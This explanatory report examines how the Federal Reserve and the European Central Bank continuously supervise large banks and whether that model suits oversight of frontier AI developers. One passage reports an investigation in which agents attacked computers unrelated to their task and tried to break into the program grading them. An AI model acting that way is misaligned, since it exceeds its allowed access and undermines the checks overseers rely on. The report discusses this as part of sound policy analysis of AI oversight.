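# Continuous Supervision of Large Banks as a Model for Overseeing Frontier AI Developers

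## What bank supervision is and why large banks get so much of it

A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, and some writers propose that governments oversee them roughly as they oversee the largest banks. In the United States and the euro area, a team of officials monitors each very large bank all year. They read its internal documents, question its staff, examine selected parts of the business in depth and order the bank to fix problems. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of these AI companies, drew on this practice in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wants outside evaluators to work permanently inside every frontier AI developer, meaning every company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability. He cited banking as a precedent, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese account of a CNBC report. Whether banking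 is a good precedent depends on what bank supervisors do and why governments thought banks needed them.

### Regulation, supervision and enforcement

Regulation, supervision and enforcement are different activities, though people often call everything a government does to a bank "regulation". In the narrow sense, regulation is making general rules that bind every firm of a certain kind. Supervision is ongoing oversight of a particular firm by officials who can demand non-public information and use judgement about what to require. Enforcement is punishing a firm that has broken a rule or defied a binding order.

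The Harvard law professor Daniel Tarullo, in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, describes how regulation, supervision and enforcement all existed in a simple form under the National Banking Act of 1863. The regulation required every national bank to deposit US government bonds with the Treasury, equal to the bank notes it had in circulation. The public used those notes as money, and the bonds protected their value. Supervision was the job of examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the agency that charters national banks. If an examiner found a bank lending carelessly, he could demand that it change its practices, even if it had deposited all its bonds and broken no law. Enforcement meant that if a bank failed to deposit the bonds, the OCC could close it by putting it into receivership.

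The examiner's demand had no legal force. If the bank ignored him, the OCC could respond only when the bank was also violating the Act and the Comptroller was willing to close it. Closure was a real threat, but it would often have deprived businesses of credit. Congress later gave the banking agencies milder tools. In 1966 it let them remove bank officials and order banks to stop unsafe practices, and in 1978 it let them impose fines. Most of what supervisors tell banks is still not legally binding, but Tarullo writes that banks usually comply anyway.

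Bank rules have multiplied since the 1980s and now fill half a dozen volumes of the federal code, but Tarullo argues that supervision still requires judgement because banks can satisfy a rule while defeating its purpose. After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, regulators required banks to hold capital, the equity that absorbs losses, against every line of credit they had committed to provide. Tarullo has heard that some banks now offer lines that are formally uncommitted, while assuring the customer informally that the money will be there. The bank then carries much the same risk with less capital. Banks do not formally report uncommitted lines to regulators, so only someone with access to the inside of the bank would notice. Tarullo more or less admits that this account is hearsay, but it shows clearly how a bank could get around the rule.

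By the same reasoning, he argues that supervisors should stop banks from subverting existing rules but should not quietly raise the requirements. Where there is no rule, supervisors have to decide for themselves how much risk society should bear in exchange for more lending. In the 1960s, when banks faced few detailed rules, supervisors effectively made that decision for the whole country, one bank at a time. If a government sent supervisors into AI developers before it had written many rules, they would, like bank examiners in the 1960s, have supervisory discretion (the freedom to decide what to investigate and demand where no rule dictates the answer) over nearly everything.

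The OCC's November 2026 framework for examining how banks use generative AI and autonomous agents is a current example of such discretion. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* explains that the framework creates no new requirements for banks, but helps examiners judge each use by its consequences and by how freely the system can act. A simple program authorized to start payments may therefore worry an examiner more than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal memos.

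### Why governments supervise banks

Deposit insurance is part of the reason governments supervise banks so closely. If a bank lent recklessly, its depositors would normally withdraw their money or demand more interest, and either response would restrain the bank. But the federal government has insured deposits since the 1930s, so insured depositors have little reason to care what the bank does with their money. An insured bank can also borrow from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, when it runs short of cash. And if investors believe the government will rescue a very large bank whatever happens, they will keep funding it too. Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that protection against the consequences of a risk encourages people to take more of it.

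Bank failures also harm outsiders. A bank's shareholders can lose what they invested, but they have no reason to count the harm to others when they decide how much risk to run. A failed bank may leave its creditors unpaid and cause them to fail too. Its failure may frighten the depositors of other banks that look similar. If it sells assets in a hurry, it pushes down the price of the same assets that others hold. And when many banks are weak at once, they stop lending even to sound businesses, which deepens a recession.

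A bank does not have to be one of the very largest for its failure to raise fears about other banks. Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank, which ranked 16th, 29th and 14th among US banks at the end of 2022, all failed within a few months in the spring of 2023. The first two failures alone raised enough fear of contagion that the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the deposit insurer took what Tarullo describes as extraordinary measures over a weekend.

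Moral hazard and harm to outsiders are reasons to limit the risks that banks take, but they don't explain why officials need to look inside the banks. Many industries harm outsiders, and governments often manage with a rule and an occasional inspection. Tarullo argues that banks differ because outsiders cannot see the risk and it can grow very quickly.

A bank's balance sheet can show investors what share of its assets consists of loans on commercial property, but not how carefully the bank checked the borrowers or whether the buildings have since lost value. The quality of most products becomes clear soon after they are made, but borrowers may keep up payments on a bad loan until the next recession, and a bank can go on accumulating such loans for years. Because its main input is money, a bank can also shift its funds to whatever looks profitable that quarter, without having to retool as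 a car maker would to enter a new line of business. An official who visits once a year may therefore find that the bank's business has changed substantially since the last visit.

### Why the largest banks have their own teams

A systemically important bank is one so large or connected that its failure could damage the whole financial system. The Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries set up in 2009 in response to the crisis, publishes a list of such banks every November. Its *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025) traces the practice to a set of 2011 measures that the Board intended to address both systemic risk and moral hazard. The 2026 list has 29 banks, according to Gandel's Reuters report, *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises* (2026). Each listed bank must hold extra capital, and higher-ranked banks must hold more. The Federal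 Reserve sets the amount for American banks. JPMorgan Chase is the only bank in the highest occupied category. The Board tries to keep the category above it empty so that no bank has an incentive to grow into it, according to a Hungarian report on the list, Portfolio's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026).

Eight of the 29 are American: Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley, State Street and Wells Fargo. The Federal Reserve created a separate programme for the largest firms in 2010, after concluding from the crisis that its supervision of them had been deficient. The programme was long known as LISCC and is now called GSIB. Each of the eight has a supervisory team assigned to it alone, whose job is to know the bank's strategy, risks and management in detail. The team works with specialists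 who study a single subject, such as capital or liquidity, across all the banks.

The case for giving a large bank a separate team is that the reasons for supervising any bank apply to it especially strongly. A bank like Citigroup is more opaque than a small lender because it does many more things, and it can do much more harm to outsiders. The Federal Reserve also wants these teams to give it early warning of weaknesses at one firm that might spread to the broader economy, which it could hardly get from a visit to a small bank.

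At least once a year, the Federal Reserve gives each of the eight confidential supervisory ratings for capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. Until the Federal Reserve revised the system in November 2025, a "deficient" rating in any one of these areas largely barred a bank from expanding and created a presumption that the regulator would take enforcement action, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025). About two-thirds of large US firms had at least one "deficient" rating in the Federal Reserve's November 2024 report.

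By law, ratings, findings and most of what passes between a bank and its supervisors are confidential supervisory information. The Federal Reserve now publishes the *LISCC manuals* its staff use to supervise these banks, but it has blacked out some passages for this reason. Tarullo points out that the public usually sees supervision only after a bank has failed, when an inspector general reports on what went wrong, so outsiders hear a lot about supervision's failures and very little about its successes.

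### The AI developers and the harms at issue

The AI counterpart to the eight banks is a smaller group whose membership is less settled. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the commentator Alberto thinks that two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, dominate the frontier in late 2026 and that the others will struggle to catch them. Most lists also include Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI. Alberto places Chinese developers further behind. An overseer would have to decide which developers to include, and revise that decision more often than the Financial Stability Board changes its list of banks, which has had the same 29 members since 2023.

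The harms Amodei names are loss of control over AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. In the framework it published in June, Anthropic (2026) asks governments to concentrate on the catastrophic harms. Amodei (2026) adds in a later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the size of these risks depends on how carefully developers train a model, what safeguards they install, how they test them, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. If he is right, much of the evidence about these risks is inside the company, just as much of the evidence about a bank's loans is inside the bank.

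Loss of control is no longer wholly hypothetical. On August 26 the evaluation group METR published an investigation of a group of agents that OpenAI had built. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that the agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that was grading them. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports Amodei's warning that somewhat more capable agents with the same faults could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to twelve months. That is one executive's forecast, and Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW tests unreleased models for the main developers, told CNBC that his team had not seen the catastrophic consequences people fear. But he also said that a serious risk may appear only under a combination of conditions that no tester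 happened to try, so his team's experience is only weak evidence against the forecast.

By October 2026, American bank supervisors were already asking banks what limits they place on AI agents and how they would shut one down, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). But those questions go to the banks that use the models, not to the companies that train them. The federal government has dealt with the developers more haphazardly. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, object that the government is relying on laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. In the terms used above, the episode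 looks like enforcement with hardly any regulation or supervision to support it.

### What has to be settled

Measurement is probably the hardest problem. An environmental agency can measure the soot leaving a chimney and compare it with a legal limit. Tarullo notes that nobody can observe a bank's risk of failure in this way, so a rule allowing each bank a 1% risk of failing would be impossible to check. Regulators instead rely on things they can observe, chiefly capital and liquidity ratios. AI has no accepted equivalent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's 2026 proposal for governing frontier AI developed its provisions for overriding other laws far more fully than the measurement methods and danger thresholds on which everything else depends.

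It is also unclear whether access helps examiners find problems in time. The Standard's *Fed plans to overhaul bank supervision responsibilities, Bowman says* reports that an independent review of Silicon Valley Bank's collapse, commissioned by Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's top regulatory official, found that examiners had been slow to act. Silicon Valley Bank was not one of the eight and had no dedicated team of the same kind, so the finding doesn't establish what closer supervision would have achieved.

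Closer supervision also risks regulatory capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the interests of the firms it oversees. Julie Andersen Hill, a bank regulation scholar and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, told CNBC that after a crisis, critics often accuse bank supervisors of being too close to the banks. With AI, the suspicion starts earlier because the developers themselves are asking for oversight, and some critics think they want it to protect themselves from competition and liability.

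Government examiners also have legal power over a large bank. Hill stresses that they can order it to drop a line of business, limit its growth, force out its managers and, in the extreme case, close it. The evaluators in Amodei's proposal could investigate and publish their findings, but a developer could still release the model.

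## How the Federal Reserve supervises its largest banks through a year

In December 2025 the Federal Reserve published a manual that its staff use to supervise the eight systemically important American banks. It was the first of several planned releases, ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported, and Bowman said she had sought for years to make the manuals public. The 92-page *LISCC Program Operating Manual* (2025), named for the Large Institution Supervision Coordinating Committee, consists mostly of deadlines, templates and sign-offs. It is useful to anyone who wants to copy the system because it covers who may make a demand of a bank and what has to happen first. This edition dates from April 2025, so it leaves out later changes, including limits on examinations that compare several banks. The manual describes what staff are supposed to do, which may differ from what they do.

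### Who does the work

The Federal Reserve has a Board in Washington and twelve regional Reserve Banks. The eight supervised banks are headquartered in four Reserve Bank districts (Boston, New York, Richmond and San Francisco), but the programme draws staff from across the system. An operating committee of senior officials from the Board and several Reserve Banks runs the programme, while the coordinating committee it is named after only advises. The operating committee approves a single plan of work for all eight banks and reviews their ratings at the end of the year. Its chair, a senior Board official, is accountable for its decisions.

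The subject specialists work in five programmes below the operating committee. According to the Federal Reserve's *LISCC Program Structure and Governance*, the Capital programme judges whether a bank has enough capital and whether its own forecasts of losses in a crisis are reliable. The Liquidity programme reviews how a bank tests its ability to survive a cash shortage, and makes its own calculations. Governance and Controls covers how well the board of directors oversees management, how the bank identifies and limits its risks, and subjects such as cybersecurity. Recovery and Resolution assesses whether the bank could survive severe stress or, if not, fail without endangering the financial system. Monitoring and Analysis looks for new risks, but it does not grade banks or demand anything of them.

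Governance and Controls is probably the closest of the five to what an overseer of AI developers would do at first. Its supervisors assess how a firm manages its risks, and they can do much of that without calculating a ratio.

Each bank's dedicated supervisory team had about 15 to 20 people in 2014. The 2025 manual lists a head and typically two deputies for each team but gives no total. The team manages the relationship with the bank. It signs and sends the letters, and examiners from the subject programmes communicate with the bank through it. Its members are supposed to notice when problems in different departments are connected. The head of a team may serve at most five years, a limit the Federal Reserve describes as a way to support independence or guard against regulatory capture.

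The dedicated team knows the bank best, but it does not decide alone what the bank must fix. A subject programme must sponsor every examination, even one the dedicated team carries out. A manager from that programme decides on the findings in coordination with the head of the dedicated team, and any disagreement goes to more senior officials. This may further protect against capture, since the programme's managers deal with eight banks and have less reason to become attached to any one of them.

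The Federal Reserve also shares supervision of these banks with other agencies. It supervises the parent companies, while the OCC supervises the national banks that several of them own. The OCC has traditionally assigned the largest banks resident examiners, whose normal workplace is the bank itself. A Federal Reserve examination can take place by video or on site, and an on-site examination begins the day the examiners arrive. In this respect, the evaluators in Amodei's proposal would resemble the OCC's resident examiners more than the Federal Reserve's examiners. The two agencies sometimes examine a bank jointly, and the Federal Reserve expects its staff to rely on other regulators' assessments as much as possible when rating a bank.

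### Planning the year

Supervisors start each year's work with a plan. The subject programmes and dedicated teams propose reviews, and the operating committee considers the proposals for all eight banks together. The Federal Reserve's *LISCC Program Supervisory Cycle* explains that the committee does this because the plan should cover the largest risks to the banks as a group as well as to each bank.

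The 2025 manual lists about 25 recurring reviews that supervisors must carry out, although many apply only to banks with a particular kind of business. Supervisors review capital planning, liquidity and the effectiveness of the board of directors every year, and the parent company's defences against money laundering every three years. Statutes or regulations require some of these reviews, while others were added by one of the subject programmes.

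Supervisors have discretion over the rest of the plan. They may choose a subject because staff in a programme or a dedicated team are already worried about it, because something has gone wrong at the bank or a similar one, or because nobody has assessed it recently. Including neglected subjects makes sense because a supervisor who only followed up existing worries might never look at a part of the bank that seemed quiet. Staff can change the plan during the year if a new risk appears, but they need approval from senior officials and must record the change.

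### Why monitoring normally produces no findings

Between examinations, supervisors monitor the bank. They meet regularly with the heads of its main businesses, its risk managers, its internal auditors and its treasury, which manages the bank's cash and funding. They read the reports the bank produces for its own managers and the findings of its internal and external auditors, and they note when the bank has exceeded a risk limit it set for itself. If something looks odd, they ask more questions or check whether the same thing is happening at other banks.

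Sometimes the bank's existing reports don't contain what supervisors want to know, so they send out questions. If they send identical questions to two or more banks within twelve months, the Federal Reserve generally treats this as an informal data request, which the chair of the operating committee must approve and staff must enter in a register. Data that a bank already produces for its own purposes is exempt from these steps, so supervisors can get it more easily than they can make the bank produce something new. An overseer who applied the same rule to AI developers would see a great deal, but mostly about things the developers had already chosen to measure.

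Monitoring normally leads to no supervisory findings, which are formal conclusions that something is wrong and that the bank must correct it. Under the Federal Reserve's general definition, the results of monitoring could change a bank's rating, but in the programme for the eight banks only examinations are used to do so. The Federal Reserve explains that monitoring is meant to keep supervisors informed and help them decide where to look more closely, not to assess the bank.

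The separation also makes practical sense. An examination starts with written questions and ends only after several people have reviewed the evidence and recorded their disagreements. A monthly conversation with the bank's treasurer includes none of these steps. If a supervisor could turn that conversation directly into a demand, the demand might rest on one official's impression of one meeting. Bank staff may also speak more freely in a routine meeting if they know it is unlikely to end in formal criticism.

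The separation is not complete. Supervisors can confirm simple repairs through monitoring, and they can write to banks about a pattern they have seen across the industry. The manual includes sample wording from a letter about banks' liquidity in 2022. The Federal Reserve had noticed that large institutional depositors and wealthy customers were moving their money in response to interest rates, and it wrote that it expected banks to consider what this meant for the stability of their deposits. No bank received a finding, but banks usually comply anyway, as Tarullo observed, so an "expectation" in a letter may have much the same effect as a demand.

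Supervisors who do not understand a business well enough to examine it can instead conduct a topical study, such as a series of meetings at one bank about a new strategy. They can share what they learn with colleagues and may decide whether an examination is needed, but they cannot share the results with the bank's managers unless the chair of the operating committee agrees. Topical studies might help an agency that was new to AI, because officials could learn how a developer works before they had to say whether it was doing anything wrong.

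Because monitoring and examination are kept separate, a supervisor who notices something worrying in March may have to wait for an examination before the Federal Reserve can formally require the bank to fix it. Urgent cases can get an expedited examination, with perhaps three to five examiners, a narrower set of questions and an email instead of a formal letter of notice. The examiners can also reduce or skip the testing of individual transactions, which lets them reach a conclusion sooner but with less evidence.

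### Examining several banks at once

Horizontal examinations, in which examiners ask the same question at two or more banks, are central to the Federal Reserve's plans. The Federal Reserve can send a single team to every bank in the examination, or a different team to each bank with the same list of objectives. A single team is more useful when an activity is new or supervisors know little about it, because the same people see the whole range of what banks do. In either case, the examiners can adjust the questions to suit an unusual bank.

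Examining a single bank makes more sense when supervisors already know what good practice looks like, when the subject requires detailed knowledge of that bank, or when there is no time to organize a comparison.

After a horizontal examination, each bank gets its own letter. The Federal Reserve may attach a summary of the range of practices across the banks, which lets each bank see roughly where it stands. The lead examiner also writes an internal memo comparing the banks, and supervisors use the comparison to decide how severely to judge each one.

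Comparison can, to some extent, take the place of a numerical standard. No rule states how carefully a bank must check a borrower, but if seven banks verify a borrower's income and the eighth doesn't, the eighth will have trouble defending itself. An AI overseer could similarly compare how developers test a model before release. But comparison won't reveal a mistake that all eight banks make. This problem would be more serious with AI, because an overseer might have only two or three developers to compare and no long history of failures to learn good practice from.

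### One examination from start to finish

Suppose the Federal Reserve examines how one bank lends against office buildings, with fieldwork from 1 June to 26 June. The fieldwork dates are hypothetical because the manual sets no standard length, but the deadlines in this example are real.

| Step | Federal Reserve's timing | Date in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Managers review the plan for the examination | At least 50 days before fieldwork | 12 April |
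| The dedicated team notifies the bank | At least 37 days before fieldwork | 25 April |
| The bank delivers its documents | 7 days before fieldwork | 25 May |
| Examiners draft their individual memos | Within 7 days after fieldwork | 3 July |
| The lead examiner drafts a combined memo | Within 21 days after fieldwork | 17 July |
| Supervisors meet to decide on the findings | 35 days after fieldwork | 31 July |
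| The dedicated team sends the bank its letter | Within 60 days after fieldwork | 25 August |
| The bank submits a repair plan | Generally within 45 days of the letter | 9 October |
| The Federal Reserve replies to the plan | Generally within 30 days of receiving it | 8 November |

Preparation begins eight to twelve weeks before the fieldwork. The lead examiner, who may come from the dedicated team or the Capital programme, drafts a scope memo. This sets out why the Federal Reserve is examining the subject, which questions the examiners must answer, who is responsible for each, and how they will select loans to test. In this case, one question might be whether the bank checks how much rent a building brings in before lending against it. The memo also lists any related problems that supervisors have already told the bank to fix. Managers from the Capital programme then review the memo, with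 advice from the head of the dedicated team or a deputy.

Next the dedicated team sends the bank an entry letter, known in older Federal Reserve documents as a first-day letter. It gives the dates and goals of the examination, names the examiners, and lists the documents and meetings they want. The bank gets at least 30 days to respond. If the examiners have questions after reading the documents, the lead examiner checks with the dedicated team before asking the bank, to avoid requesting something the team already has.

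During the fieldwork the examiners interview managers and test transactions by picking individual loans and tracing them through the bank's files. If the bank's written policy requires a fresh valuation of every building, the examiners can learn only from the files whether loan officers obtained one. The examiners meet regularly, often weekly, to share their findings. At the end of the fieldwork they hold a "soft close" meeting with the bank, where they clear up factual questions and mention possible concerns.

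Each examiner then writes a memo and grades the assigned area as satisfactory, needs improvement or unsatisfactory. A satisfactory area can still have minor problems. An area is unsatisfactory if its weaknesses need immediate attention, including from the board of directors, and the examiners doubt that management can deal with them.

The rules on disagreement are strict. Others may correct the grammar of an examiner's memo, but only the examiner may make other changes. A lead examiner who disagrees with the memo records the disagreement in their own combined memo. A separate record tracks every proposed finding through each stage of review, and any reviewer who disagrees with an earlier one must explain why. If one examiner considers the bank's outdated valuations a serious weakness and the lead examiner considers them a minor lapse, both opinions reach the people who make the decision.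 A manager can still overrule the examiner, but cannot easily hide the examiner's objection.

The decision is made at a meeting called a vetting, attended by managers from the Capital programme, the lead examiner and the leaders of the bank's dedicated team. The Federal Reserve describes the people who vet findings as experienced supervisors from across the programme. They often compare the problem with similar problems at other banks, which can show the examiners that it is more common or more unusual than they thought. If somebody dissents, more senior officials have to resolve the disagreement, and the programme may hold a second vetting before its steering committee. The committee may also consider a finding that could change the bank's rating or lead to enforcement action. An examiner who believes that the others have not properly considered a serious objection can take it to an independent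 contact.

After the vetting, the lead examiner drafts a supervisory letter to the bank's directors and senior managers. A review group checks that the letter matches the vetting decisions. Before the letter goes out, the examiners hold an exit meeting with the bank to present their results. The bank never sees the examiners' memos or the record of their disagreements.

If the bank has to change something, the letter must contain a formal demand. Examiners may not add written advice on lesser problems. They may make a suggestion aloud at the exit meeting, but they must tell the bank that the Federal Reserve will not follow up on it. The manual gives the example of suggesting that a bank, after using its emergency funding plan, review what happened. The rule probably exists because a bank may treat even a mild written comment from its supervisor as an order and spend money obeying it.

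### How a bank gets a demand closed

The demand in the letter takes one of two forms. A matter requiring attention is a weakness the bank must correct within a reasonable time. A matter requiring immediate attention is more urgent, and may pose a significant risk to the bank's safety, involve a serious breach of the law, threaten significant harm to consumers, or repeat a criticism the bank has failed to act on. In the example, outdated valuations on a small number of loans would probably be a matter requiring attention. If the bank had promised two years earlier to correct them and done nothing, supervisors could make it a matter requiring immediate attention.

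The bank replies with a plan and a timetable. If the plan is inadequate, the bank has to submit another. One Federal Reserve official is responsible for tracking the matter and must record the bank's progress at least every 90 days. The official meets the bank's managers and auditors and can extend the deadline if the bank's request seems reasonable.

When the managers think they have fixed the problem, the bank's internal audit department normally checks their work. Examiners then verify the fix. If the Federal Reserve has judged the audit department effective, examiners may rely fully on its work for an ordinary matter, provided they review its files, but only partly for an urgent one. If it has judged the department ineffective, they must do their own testing. They must also test each main requirement of a formal or informal enforcement action themselves, however good the auditors are.

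One to three examiners can usually verify a fairly simple repair within ten business days. In the example, they might sample recent loans and check that each has a new valuation. If the repair works, a manager from the subject programme approves the closure and the bank gets a letter saying so. If it doesn't, the matter stays open and the bank has to produce a revised plan. Supervisors can also reclassify an ordinary matter as an urgent one, or move to enforcement.

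A handful of officials can follow many repairs at a very large bank because the bank's own auditors do much of the checking. This would be harder to copy at an AI developer without a comparable department. The overseer would have to test the repairs itself or persuade the developer to build an audit department it could trust, which could take years.

The Federal Reserve's deadlines also apply much more to its paperwork than to the bank's repairs. In the example, about seven months pass from the start of preparation in early April to the reply to the bank's plan in November. The bank can start fixing its valuations before then, but the manual sets no general limit on how long the repair may take or how long the bank may wait for examiners to verify it. Office loans usually go bad slowly enough for this to be tolerable, but a dangerous fault in a newly released AI model might need to be fixed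 sooner.

### The annual rating

At the end of the cycle, supervisors base the bank's three ratings on the year's examinations. The dedicated team and the subject programmes propose the ratings together. The operating committee then reviews them for all eight banks, and its chair gives final approval. Supervisors first set the capital rating in the middle of the year, after the annual review of the banks' capital plans, and reconsider it at the end of the cycle.

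The ratings need not depend only on the number of findings, because several small weaknesses in different departments may have a common cause, such as a board that asks too few questions. The dedicated team is best placed to notice this because it takes part in all the examinations. The governance rating in particular draws on the work of the Capital, Liquidity, and Recovery and Resolution programmes as well as its own. The head of the dedicated team presents the ratings to the bank's board, and an annual letter brings together the year's main criticisms.

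The Federal Reserve reviews the quality of this work in detail. Reviewers aim to sample at least 25% of open and closed demands each quarter and check whether the records are complete, clear and up to date. Senior officials receive a quarterly report on how much of the plan staff have completed, how many demands are open and how old they are, and what share of letters went out after the 60-day deadline. These figures can show that a team is slow or careless, but not whether it examined the right things or made the bank less likely to fail.

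## How the European Central Bank's joint supervisory teams work

Each of the euro area's twenty-one countries has its own bank supervisor, but the largest banks operate in many of these countries at once, a problem the Federal Reserve does not face. Since 2014, the European Central Bank (ECB) has supervised the largest banks directly, while national authorities supervise the rest under its oversight. This arrangement, called the Single Supervisory Mechanism, is probably a better guide than the American system to what would happen if several governments tried to oversee the same AI developer together.

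The ECB (2026) counted 113 banking groups under its direct supervision in January 2025, compared with the eight in the Federal Reserve's programme. National authorities supervised another 1,828 banks later that year, most of them in Germany and Austria, but these held only about 15% of the sector's assets. The European list is longer partly because it includes banks that are very important to one small country but much less so to the world economy.

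The ECB spent €689.8 million on supervision in 2025, excluding spending by national authorities. It recovers the money from the banks through annual fees, and larger and riskier banks pay more. The fees came to 0.16% of the banks' administrative costs and depreciation, so a similar levy would be a small burden on a large company.

### Who belongs to a team

A 2014 regulation, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 3 Joint supervisory teams* (2014), requires a joint supervisory team of ECB and national officials for every significant bank. An ECB official, called the coordinator, leads the team. Sub-coordinators from the national authorities are each responsible for a subject or a country, and a group of experts works with them. According to the ECB's *Joint Supervisory Teams*, the team's size depends on the bank's size, business and risks.

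A team's membership follows the structure of the bank, as it did in Bulgaria. When the ECB began supervising large Bulgarian banks in 2020, three of them belonged to Belgian, Greek and Italian groups that already had teams, so Bulgarian officials joined those teams. A fourth, DSK Bank, belonged to a Hungarian group that the ECB did not supervise, and it got its own team.

National officials are useful on the teams because they know the country's law and property market and can read the bank's documents in the original language. Of the 113 groups, 32 asked the ECB to send its formal decisions in an official language other than English. But a national official may also want the country's biggest bank to do well, or may have spent years approving what it did, so the coordinator generally comes from a different country from the bank. The ECB's *State of play regarding the nationality of Joint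 Supervisory Team coordinators* (2017), a letter to a member of the European Parliament, explains that this is meant to foster and emphasise neutrality, and acknowledges some exceptions when the system was new.

Coordinators serve for three to five years, and the other members rotate too. The Federal Reserve has a similar five-year limit, and whether such limits prevent capture is a separate question. The rule that coordinators come from outside the bank's home country addresses the danger that an overseer may go easy on a firm because it is a national champion. The American system has no particular defence against this. An American agency overseeing American AI developers would have the same conflict of interest and no foreign coordinator to offset it.

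### Why someone else leads the inspections

The joint supervisory team monitors the bank all year, but a separate team with its own head leads the on-site inspections. The supervisory team can ask for an inspection, helps plan it, and afterwards makes sure the bank fixes the problems the inspectors found. The ECB has also set up a separate business unit for on-site supervision, as reported in Retail Banker International's *ECB overhauls regulatory arm to strengthen banking supervision*.

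Separating inspectors from the standing team means that they don't have to judge their own earlier work. Suppose a coordinator has met a bank's head of risk every month for three years and has told her superiors each year that the bank checks its borrowers properly. If she then led an inspection of those checks, a bad result would count against her earlier judgement as well as against the bank. An inspector who has never met the head of risk has no such record to defend, but he also knows less about the bank and has to rely on the standing team for that knowledge.

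An inspection usually takes several months from preparation to final report. The ECB started 163 of them in 2025, including 40 on credit risk, 31 on internal governance and 22 on information technology. It also started 77 investigations of the mathematical models that some banks use to calculate how much capital they need. On-site work cost €104.5 million, or roughly €435,000 per inspection or investigation if that figure covers both. In 2026 the ECB began to introduce shorter and more targeted inspections.

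Banks requested more than 90% of the model investigations, generally to get approval for a new or altered model. Investigators still made an average of 16 findings per investigation, almost half of them of high severity. These banks' capital ratios depend on such models, so somebody has to check the models before relying on the ratios.

In 2025 the ECB also began threat-led penetration tests, in which specialists attack a bank's systems as a real intruder might. An EU law on digital resilience gave it this task. These tests are perhaps the ECB's closest equivalent to testing an AI model for dangerous behaviour, since the testers learn what the system does under attack and not only what the bank claims about it in documents.

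### The yearly review

Everything the supervisors learn goes into an annual assessment called the Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process, or SREP. The team scores four elements:

- the bank's business model, including whether it can go on making a profit;
- its internal governance and risk management;
- the risks to its capital, such as bad loans, trading losses, changes in interest rates and failures of its computer systems;
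- the risks to its liquidity and funding.

Supervisors use these scores to set an overall score from 1 (low risk) to 4 (high risk), and can add a plus or minus to a 2 or a 3. The average in 2025 was 2.5, according to the ECB's *Aggregated results of the 2025 SREP* (2025). No bank received a 1 in 2023, 2024 or 2025, and about a quarter scored 3 or worse.

Inspections can change a bank's scores. Supervisory teams had asked for a series of inspections of how banks manage the risk of changing interest rates, and in 2025 more scores changed in this area than in any other. The ECB attributes the changes partly to the inspectors' findings, and partly to movements in interest rates and a revision of its own method.

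The bank takes part throughout the process. Towards the end of each year, it receives a simplified plan of the next year's work that will involve it. Its managers and the team discuss the results of stress tests, which estimate the bank's losses in a severe recession. ECB officials sometimes attend a bank's board meetings to help them judge how well it is governed (*ECB Attendance at Bank Board Meetings*, 2023). There they can observe things the minutes may leave out, such as whether anyone challenges the chief executive, although directors may behave differently when a supervisor is in the room.

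In 2025 banks received draft decisions by the end of July and final decisions by the end of October, which left up to three months for objections. A bank received a short letter instead of a full decision if its risks were stable and the ECB had no new requirement to impose.

Most scores don't change from one year to the next. In 2025, 75% of banks kept the same overall score, and Bentzien (2026), in *EZB*, puts the share at 86% for the 108 banks in the 2026 review. Banks' risks may change this slowly, but the ECB also now spreads much of the assessment over several years. Supervisors therefore don't look closely at every element every year, and a score that nobody has re-examined is likely to stay the same.

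### How a score becomes a capital requirement

All banks in the euro area must meet the same legal minimum for capital. After the annual review, the ECB can require a particular bank to hold more, to cover risks that the minimum misses or understates. This extra amount, called the Pillar 2 requirement, is binding and averages around 2.1% of a bank's assets, with riskier assets counting for more. The ECB also gives each bank a non-binding target, called Pillar 2 guidance, based on how much capital the bank would lose in the stress test.

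For example, the ECB set Commerzbank's Pillar 2 requirement for 2027 at 2.10%, slightly less than the year before. Commerzbank, one of Germany's largest banks, must meet at least 56.25% of this requirement with common equity, the most dependable form of capital, and can meet the rest with other instruments. The table shows how the common equity part counts toward the total, using figures from *EZB-Bankenaufsicht* (2026), an article for investors.

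| Part of Commerzbank's common equity requirement | Share of risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|
| Legal minimum | 4.50% |
| Bank-specific Pillar 2 requirement | 1.18% |
| Capital conservation buffer | 2.50% |
| Buffer for systemically important banks | 1.25% |
| Buffer that authorities vary with the credit cycle | 0.77% |
| Buffer for risks in particular sectors | 0.06% |
| Total | 10.26% |

If Commerzbank's common equity fell below 10.26%, the bank would face restrictions on dividends, share buybacks and bonuses. It had 14.4% at the end of June, according to Dow Jones Newswires' *Kapitalanforderungen an Commerzbank für 2027 reduziert* (2026). Deutsche Bank's Pillar 2 requirement is higher than Commerzbank's, at 2.60%, down from 2.85% the year before, according to Dow Jones Newswires' *Eigenkapitalanforderungen für Deutsche Bank gesunken* (2026). For every €100 billion of risk-weighted assets,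 the ECB's judgement therefore adds €2.6 billion to Deutsche Bank's required capital and €2.1 billion to Commerzbank's.

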